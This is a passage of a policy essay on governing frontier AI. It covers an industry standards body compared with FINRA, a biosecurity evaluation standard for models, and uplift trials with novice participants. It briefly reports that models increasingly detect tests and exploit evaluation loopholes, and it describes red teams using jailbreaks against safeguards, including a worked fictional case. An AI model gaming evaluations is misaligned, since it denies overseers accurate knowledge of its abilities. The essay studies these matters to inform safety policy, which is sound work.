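If the Standards Authority found that a developer had skipped a required biosecurity test, the developer could run the test, or it could resign and keep selling its model, because no law would require it to be a member. The Authority might collect a fine under a membership contract, but only from a company that had agreed to one and valued its membership enough to pay.

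Expelling a member would be harder for the Standards Authority than for FINRA, which can expel one of its 3,200 firms without much effect. If the Standards Authority expelled Google, it would lose one of its three founders and perhaps a large part of its budget.

A supervisor also gives a self-regulator a reason to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that an industry body's best strategy, if left alone, is to write one set of rules that satisfies its legal duties and then stop. Under Thomas's design, a federal agency could request a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Companies would usually prefer to write their own rule. The Standards Authority would not face this threat from an agency, although a bad accident or a bill in Congress might have a similar effect.

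Its access to models would also depend on its members' goodwill. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), written by two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist. The paper points out that evaluators currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. It proposes that companies promise money and access together for several years, so that neither can be "quietly withdrawn". The promise should also cover unreleased models that a company uses internally. The three founders could put this promise in a contract without any new law.

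A body that tests frontier models would face a secrecy problem that FINRA never had in inspecting brokerage firms, because its tests might uncover new ways to make weapons. Nguyen and colleagues also expect a body with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest that a small group of intelligence staff with security clearances should help improve the tests but not write them. The body would publish its ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most dangerous details. A private body could not classify information or grant its staff security clearances, so it would need the government's help even if it wanted no government supervision.

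A voluntary body could still put pressure on companies. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, describes private organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and meaningful sanctions, which work through membership, certification and access to markets. If banks and hospitals bought only from certified developers, losing a certificate would be expensive. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow standards approved by the government's AI testing centre, which would not require a new statute. Nobody has announced such a purchasing condition for the Standards Authority's certificates.

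### Expertise and speed

The best argument for letting the AI industry set and police its own standard is that it employs most of the people with the expertise to do so. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows agencies to pay civil servants. An industry-funded body could pay that much. Thomas also proposes that companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, while the body's permanent staff would answer to its board.

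A private body can also move faster. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI "moves on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking". An ISO standard takes about three years, but Hassabis wanted new tests every quarter.

A less obvious advantage of a non-profit board is its independence from politicians. Since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that an AI regulator inside the government would always follow the party in power. The president cannot dismiss the members of a non-profit board, so the board could keep its standards steady from one administration to the next.

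A purely voluntary body would also avoid a constitutional problem. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private group's rules cannot become binding law without government approval. Rules that companies accept by contract don't raise this problem, so the three founders could begin at once. Thomas's full design, by contrast, needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

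These are good reasons to involve the industry, but they don't show that it should be in charge. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same advantages through high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, and argues only that it never has. Speed also helps less if nobody knows how to write a good test. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and that a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date. They want the body to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and to admit openly that its early results are provisional.

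### Who pays, and who decides

Critics worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. An AI standards body that depended on money from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a similar reason to write tests that those companies' models could pass.

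They propose dividing the work and the funding. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the people who define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. These might include RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which knows about civil rights. This would address the conflict of interest more thoroughly than FINRA's public majority does, but it would need outside money, and the paper does not identify a donor.

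Thomas relies more on the make-up of the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new governor would need the votes of a majority of each group. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, since any given rule costs some developers more than others. That seems right for a rule that only one company finds expensive. It is less reassuring for a rule that would delay everyone's next model, because all the members would then have the same reason to oppose it.

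FINRA's record suggests that neither a public majority nor a federal supervisor ends disputes over self-regulation. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called FINRA's rulebook revision a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but with stricter SEC supervision. Some lawmakers questioned whether it had a right to exist, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026).

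Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, written for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, similarly draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas could reply that a supervised body is a form of public oversight, since a federal agency would approve its rules and could overrule it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make that argument for the Standards Authority, because it has no supervisor.

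### Outsiders and antitrust law

A standard written by a few companies can also disadvantage the rest. The three founders keep their leading models closed, so they can monitor how people use them. If the standard required monitoring after release, a developer that lets anyone download its model would fail even if its model were harmless, because it cannot see how people use the downloaded copies.

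Hassabis tried to address this concern by giving open-source representatives board seats and applying the same tests to open and closed models. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open models out of the self-regulatory body and put them under the federal supervisor's rules. The supervisor could keep a register of approved open models and pay for their testing with public money. Without a supervisor, the Standards Authority would have to either admit open-model developers or leave them without a standard.

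The definition of a frontier developer matters for the same reason. Thomas would start with anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models reach. A lower threshold would burden smaller companies with the cost of compliance, while a higher one would deny them a vote on the rules. Thomas has the supervisor set the threshold, rather than the founders as in a private body, because established companies would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

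Such choices could put the founders in conflict with antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls antitrust "the central limiting doctrine" for private governance of AI. Rivals in many industries legally write technical standards together, and publishing a common method for testing models would probably raise few legal problems. An agreement to hold back any model that failed the test would be riskier because customers would have to wait for products the companies could otherwise have sold, and Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would be riskier still.

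This gives a private body's lawyers a reason to prefer weak standards. The agreements that would do most to stop a race between developers also look most like a cartel. Open procedures, a fair hearing for companies that object and strict limits on the information that members share would reduce the antitrust risk. Both ways of removing it require government action. Thomas proposes an antitrust exception in a new statute. Until Congress passes one, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt them from antitrust liability.

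### Would self-regulation keep the law away?

Some critics oppose industry self-regulation altogether. In *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) argues that fear of AI is no reason to let companies regulate themselves, and calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. An industry body that appears to be dealing with the problem gives politicians less reason to pass a law, and companies can cite it to oppose any state or federal bill.

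Supporters, by contrast, expect voluntary tests to lead to compulsory ones. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would try the tests voluntarily, and the tests would become compulsory once they had been shown to work. Lawmakers could then adopt a tested method that they could not easily have written themselves. Thomas adds that the likely alternative to self-regulation is more improvised intervention of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June 2026.

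The events of 2026 support both sides in part. The companies had asked for federal oversight and the administration failed to agree on it, so they did not create the Standards Authority to escape supervision. But the private half of the plan went ahead while the public half stalled, as critics had feared. Clayton's task force could make its approval of an industry body conditional on a public majority on the board or guaranteed access to models. Congress would still have to authorize compulsory membership and binding rules.

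## What would a biosecurity evaluation standard contain?

A biosecurity standard could give the White House accord's outside auditors something specific to check. Governments, companies and biologists have already drafted most of its parts. The fullest draft is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). It gives voluntary guidelines for preventing deliberate misuse of AI models, and a long appendix applies them to chemical and biological weapons. The Institute released this second draft in January 2025, before it became CAISI, and NIST's list of the centre's news shows no final version.

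The other main sources are the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety frameworks and researchers at Johns Hopkins University. They agree on much of the method. Most of their disagreements, and most of what they leave unspecified, concern how much danger is acceptable.

### Which models and which harms

NIST AI 800-1 covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but not smaller specialised ones, although its appendix names protein design models as another important source of risk. These biological design models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and a scientist might use one to design an enzyme or part of a vaccine. Many cannot answer written questions, so chatbot tests cannot evaluate them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial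 Intelligence Models*, want evaluations to cover both general-purpose and biological design models. They suggest testing design models with computational tasks instead of the question banks used for chatbots.

Design models would be hard to bring under a voluntary standard. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that excluded viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms from a genome model's training data. Within weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had trained it further on such viruses. Academic norms favour publishing a model's weights, and as of March 2024 no academic developer of a biological model had published a method for testing its risks.

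Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent operating biological tools may have abilities that testers would not see if they tested the agent and the tools separately. A standard should therefore require a chatbot's developer to test it with the design tools that a user could easily connect to it.

The sources also differ on which harms matter. Pannu and colleagues would focus on outbreaks that could spread widely among people, animals or plants, whether they began with an attack or a laboratory accident. They argue that testing for every possible biological misdeed is infeasible and would hold back too much research. NIST AI 800-1 focuses on deliberate misuse, but includes chemicals and diseases that do not spread from person to person. Pannu and colleagues' narrower list suits a first standard better, because few people have the expertise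 to run the tests and a pandemic would be far harder to contain than a local attack.

### Who the attacker is and where AI might help

A model's danger depends partly on who uses it. An experienced virologist learns little from advice that could save a beginner months. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile describes a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The appendix to the institute's guidance gives three examples of attackers outside government, which are an organised violent group with some money, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It treats states separately because they often have their own scientists and laboratories.

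The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological safety evaluations divides an attack into six stages: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and amplifying its effects. AI won't help equally at every stage. It may be able to explain why an experiment failed, but it can't supply a laboratory. The Institute's draft similarly describes attackers who overcome the technical obstacles but still lack equipment or materials. It also lists motivation as an obstacle, since a model that makes a hard project look manageable could encourage someone to attempt it.

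Pannu and colleagues would test for general capabilities rather than for particular pathogens or attack scenarios. They argue that lists of pathogens can't keep up with new technology and give a false sense of security, and that nobody can predict exactly how a future terrorist will misuse biology. Their tests would use seven categories from US policy on dual-use research, which is research that could do either great good or serious harm. These include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating one that no longer exists in nature.

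An auditor can check a scenario more easily than a broad capability, but a developer could choose scenarios in which its model looks harmless. A standard could prevent that by requiring every set of scenarios to cover at least the seven categories. Government agencies, which hold classified information about real groups, could advise on which scenarios deserve the most expensive tests.

### The tests

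The sources broadly agree on the types of test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker and adapt their questions to the model's answers. In a controlled study, researchers measure uplift by comparing participants who use the model with others who use ordinary resources such as internet search. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds tests in which the model must give usable guidance on a realistic task, and specialists grade the answer against written criteria. Where the real task would be dangerous, testers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar technical problems.

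Evaluators would normally start with cheap automated tests, and can stop there if the results raise no concerns. If the results are worrying or unclear, they bring in experts and then perhaps run trials with people, which NIST covers in a separate draft, SP 2400-801.

Götting and colleagues published a hard benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 text-and-image questions about problems in laboratory experiments. The questions cover practical knowledge that specialists learn in the laboratory and rarely write down. To score a point, a respondent has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. Developers have released several generations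 of models since, so these scores are a historical starting point and don't show what models can do in 2026.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could help a beginner make a weapon. Each question describes the problem clearly, but someone without training might not know which details to describe. The beginner would also have to carry out the advice by hand. To set the human baseline, the Institute recommends giving experts suitable incentives and all the tools they would normally use, because a carelessly measured baseline makes a model look more capable than it is.

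A low score on a benchmark that is easier than the real task can be more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the easier questions will almost certainly fail the real task too. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. They expect a dangerous model to pass the benchmark 99% of the time, and a harmless one to pass 90% of the time because most new models know textbook material. By Bayes' rule, a fail cuts the probability of danger to (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 2%. A pass raises it only to about 22%.

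Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. Evaluators can still use such a benchmark to clear a small model that fails it, but not a frontier model, because frontier models all pass. The Institute noted in January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than real misuse, which limited the value of those tests. A standard that named particular benchmarks would need a rule for retiring them.

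### How hard the testers must try

A dangerous model can look safe if its testers don't draw out its full ability. Evaluators call drawing out this ability "elicitation". The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends improving the prompts, giving the model tools and training it further for the task. When American and British government testers gave models a programming environment and biology software, the models did better on DNA and protein tasks.

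Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), but this helps an attacker only if they can recognise the right answer. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers run many of their biology tests before they add safeguards.

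Nobody has settled how much effort is enough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the published history of its safety framework that some tests in the framework's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Attackers may also have more time than testers, or discover better techniques after release. The draft NIST AI 800-1 recommends that evaluators allow for that gap when they interpret results, but gives no formula for doing so.

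The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Extra effort by testers may not fix this, but a standard could at least require developers to report the hours, tools and computing power used in a test, so that readers can compare them with what an attacker might have.

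### Capability thresholds

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared six companies' frameworks as of May 2025. It found that they used slight variations of one core threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with little scientific training significant help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon. Anthropic's latest wording is in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its 2025 framework remains the basis of its approach.

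| Developer and date of wording | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
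| Google DeepMind, as of May 2025 | Someone with few resources | Cause an event with mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model crosses Anthropic's if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human help. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the need to measure how much a model helps people with little skill.

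All these thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge what those words mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI's wording could refer to helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. These readings describe very different levels of danger. Among a million people with a suitable background, 0.01% would be a hundred.

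The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose beginners can complete 10% of a set of harmless laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 25% with everything available today, and 30% with a new model. The model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with today's, which include rival models. OpenAI uses the fixed year, while NIST AI 800-1 recommends comparing with existing tools. Comparing only with existing tools could make every release look harmless while the total danger kept growing, but comparing with a fixed year can make one developer look responsible for progress that others made. A standard could require both figures, since the total matters for society's defences and the model's own contribution matters for the decision about that model.

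A harder dispute is whether to set a numerical threshold in advance. Pannu and colleagues want developers to tie test results to thresholds and safeguards set beforehand. They describe an early Anthropic trigger of this kind, which required the company to consult experts if people below expert level were more than 25% more accurate on advanced weapons questions when using its model than with Google alone. Anthropic has since moved away from such triggers. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on an overall argument about the risk.

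A numerical score is easy to audit, but it may measure the wrong thing, since answering questions accurately is only part of making a weapon. An overall argument can include more evidence, but the developer writes it and decides whether it is convincing. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic also changes its policy's wording often. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and rewrote the threshold for new weapons in May.

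The standard could avoid some of this dispute by requiring developers to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever tests cannot rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The rule would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests, because they would need good evidence to drop the safeguards.

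### Tests of the safeguards

A model that crosses a threshold may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model above the "High" threshold in the table until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that all the Forum's members have outlined safeguards in their frameworks.

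Anthropic's protections for its lower biological threshold include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The company also controls who can get exemptions, pays people who find weaknesses, and protects the model's weights against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, lists these protections among the commitments Anthropic makes whatever its competitors do. At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry defend their models even against well-funded attackers, but it does not promise to do so alone.

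The usual way to test safeguards is to have a red team try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised so that the model answers them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the team a definite goal, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have. The team should also try every level of access an attacker might get, from an ordinary account to the model's weights, and find the lowest level at which it succeeds. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier.

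There is no agreed pass mark for safeguards. The Institute acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate. In its comments on the first draft, SIIA, a software trade association, asked for recommendations without technical guidance to be labelled "aspirational". That label would be fair in a guideline, but in a standard it would let developers skip the hardest requirement. Until researchers agree on a pass mark, a standard could set a minimum amount of expert effort and require developers to report how often the red team succeeded.

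Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses can block vaccine researchers too. The Institute suggests setting access to each ability according to its balance of benefit and harm. Users might need only an identity check for abilities with many legitimate uses, and proof that they belong to a research institution for more dangerous ones. The developer would tightly restrict abilities with almost no legitimate use.

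A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer options, because users can remove many of the safeguards. For such a model, the decision depends almost entirely on the capability tests.

### Who tests, and with what access

A developer's staff know the model best, but their employer usually wants to release it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance recommends choosing independent experts for red teams and avoiding people whose incentives conflict with finding problems. It also recommends that developers remove legal obstacles, for example by waiving their terms of service, and consider letting testers use the model both with and without safeguards. For outside researchers, the draft proposes a safe harbour, under which developers promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting weaknesses.

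Anthropic's policy sets strict conditions for outside reviewers of its periodic risk reports but does not require a review for every biological risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their conclusions. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request a review.

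A biosecurity standard could borrow Anthropic's rules on independence and apply them to every model that may have crossed a biological threshold. It should also guarantee reviewers access to the model. In its policy, Anthropic promises reviewers the report and some time for questions. With those, they can find weak reasoning in the report, but not a dangerous answer from the model that the company's own testers missed.

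### What to publish and what to withhold

A detailed report on a biological test could help an attacker by revealing a new route to a weapon or by drawing attention to the model that gives the best advice. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance these dangers against the benefits of openness. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples, developers could publish the general method, the broad categories of attacker and how they chose their experts. They might restrict detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, information about specific pathogens and any new route to harm that the testers found. The draft also warns that details that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination.

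Secrecy can also hide poor testing. Pannu and colleagues surveyed twelve developers in March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed approach to biological risks. Six had published nothing on the subject. Some companies cited the danger of releasing hazardous information, but this does not explain why a developer would not say whether it had run any tests.

A workable rule would have developers publish by default the type of test, the number of questions and attempts, the testers' expertise, the overall result and the decision that followed. They could withhold the questions, the model's answers and anything that would help an attacker. An outside evaluator with suitable security arrangements would see everything and state publicly whether the omissions were justified. Anthropic already promises to mark each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to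 give a brief reason. Pannu and colleagues also propose a secure system through which developers could share their tests with one another and with governments, so that others could use a good test without its being made public.

### When to test again

NIST AI 800-1 recommends testing during training, after training and again when the developer builds the model into a product. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Its earlier policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. Waiting longer for better tests is reasonable, but a model can improve a great deal in six months.

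A fixed testing interval also misses changes outside the company. If someone else publishes a better design tool, or a jailbreak spreads online, a model that was safe in March could be dangerous in May without any change to its weights. A standard could therefore require a new test after any such event and keep the fixed interval only as a backstop. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends leaving a margin of safety, so that a small improvement after release does not immediately make the safeguards inadequate. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy specified a buffer for growth in a model's scale, but Anthropic later acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

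### An invented model goes through the standard

Suppose a company has built Heron, a chatbot that can also operate other software. The company plans to offer it through a website and keep the weights private. Because Heron can run protein design programs, the standard requires testing it both alone and with a popular design program. The main threat profile is a small group with undergraduate science degrees, modest funds and a year to work.

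Heron scores 97% on an easy biology benchmark, but the company's previous model did equally well, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish the two. On a hard troubleshooting benchmark, Heron scores 41% with a simple prompt and 58% with tools and several attempts, while specialists average 25%. Expert red-teamers find its laboratory advice accurate but its advice on obtaining materials poor. The design program makes little difference. The company has not run a trial with human participants, which would take months.

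These results don't prove that Heron would give a beginner significant help, because nobody has watched a beginner use it, but they don't rule that out either. Under the rule for unclear results, the company has to treat Heron as having crossed the threshold.

The company adds a classifier and hires an outside red team for 300 hours, the minimum in this invented standard. After 40 hours the team finds a jailbreak that gets full answers to seven of ten test requests, so the company delays the release and retrains the classifier. A second team spends 300 hours and gets one partial answer. The standard allows release only if no jailbreak works on more than one request in ten, so Heron now passes.

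The company releases Heron on its website with monitoring, and gives biologists at verified institutions fewer restrictions. It publishes the scores, the hours and both red-team results, including the failure. It withholds the jailbreak and the test questions, which the outside evaluator has seen. The next test is due in six months, or sooner if a much better design program appears.

Critics could still object to the 300 hours, since a patient group might spend 3,000. The company could reply that its monitoring would probably catch anyone who tried for that long, but it would need evidence for that too. If the company later wanted to publish Heron's weights, the same capability results would be a reason not to, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the classifier.

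## Can biological uplift be measured well enough for a standard?

The developer of the fictional Heron model never ran a trial with human participants, so it had to assume that the model might help a beginner. Real developers are often in the same position. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to watch people attempt the work with and without the model.

CAISSI is writing guidance on evaluating uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November. Anyone can comment until 22 February 2027, so evaluators don't have a final text yet. NAAIMES defines uplift relative to a "status quo". Guidance that builds on such a definition must specify what the status quo is, who the person being tested should be, and how large an improvement a trial must be able to detect.

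### How a controlled trial works

Researchers measure uplift with a design taken from medical trials. They recruit people who resemble the attackers of concern and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Without random assignment, the most motivated people might choose the AI group, which would make the model seem more helpful than it is. Both groups attempt the same tasks, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Assessors score the results without knowing who was in which group, and the researchers compare the groups' success rates.

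*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

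People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Two coordinators collected and shuffled everyone's samples before the assessors saw them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group.

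These trials can't be fully blinded, because participants know whether they have a chatbot. Someone in the internet group may feel at a disadvantage and try less hard, which would make the model look more useful than it is.

### What the trials have found

The early trials assessed written plans and answers. In 2024 RAND had 15 teams play attackers, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials, reports that the difference between the two sets of plans was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference at least that large would appear about 64% of the time even if the model had no effect. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 100 participants, also found gains that were not statistically significant.

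Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, suggested uplift. The same comparison gives a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies were tiny, with perhaps eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial had eight and found no evidence of uplift. Another laboratory pilot that year, with five people in each group, favoured the AI group but was too small to support a conclusion.

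Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a larger, computer-based study. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models, and 47 people with science and programming backgrounds typically did one long task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22% for virologists.

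The paper's abstract describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate overall, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high. A standard could prevent this confusion by requiring evaluators to report both groups' success rates.

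In the Active Site laboratory, AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

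The trial's other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their registered outcome.

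Reflection, an AI company, published a newer result in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It asked a small number of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus with the help of either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. The company acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant and contained a significant outlier, yet it concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The design can't support that conclusion, because comparing two AI models can show only which one helps more. Both could be far more useful than a search engine and still score the same. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

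### Why plans and laboratory work disagree

Participants in Zhang's study and Active Site's used models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain why one study found a large gain and the other found none. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the laboratory trial's wide interval is compatible with a real benefit, but the two studies also measured different things.

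A laboratory procedure succeeds only if every step works, while a benchmark question needs just one right answer. Suppose a procedure has three steps, which beginners pass 50%, 20% and 50% of the time, so about 5% of them finish (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a model raises the pass rate on the first step from 50% to 70%, a study of that step alone will show a large improvement, but the share who finish will rise only to 7%. Raising the pass rate on the hardest step by the same 20 points, from 20% to 40%, would double the share who finish to 10%.

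Something like this happened at Active Site. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they had more trouble with molecular cloning, which required assembling pieces of DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Beginners often could not spot errors that an expert might have noticed. They also had to learn manual techniques that are hard to describe in writing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

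Biologists disagree about how much of the failure was due to a lack of hands-on skill, which they call tacit knowledge. This matters for forecasting, because a better chatbot can correct bad advice far more easily than it can make up for a beginner's lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Active Site transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

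*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among the SecureBio scientists involved. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection against misuse. Active Site's cell-culture result gives this argument some support, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make difficult. The very low completion rate for the whole sequence is evidence against it, at least for beginners with eight weeks. The transcripts suggest that the AI group would do better if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, but they can't show how many more people would finish.

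Help with finding information may also explain the difference. On one of Zhang's long virology tasks, both groups received the scientific paper they needed, and the AI group's advantage disappeared (53.4% with AI, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had mainly been helping people find information, though the models' refusals and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected that task.

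### What the design can distort

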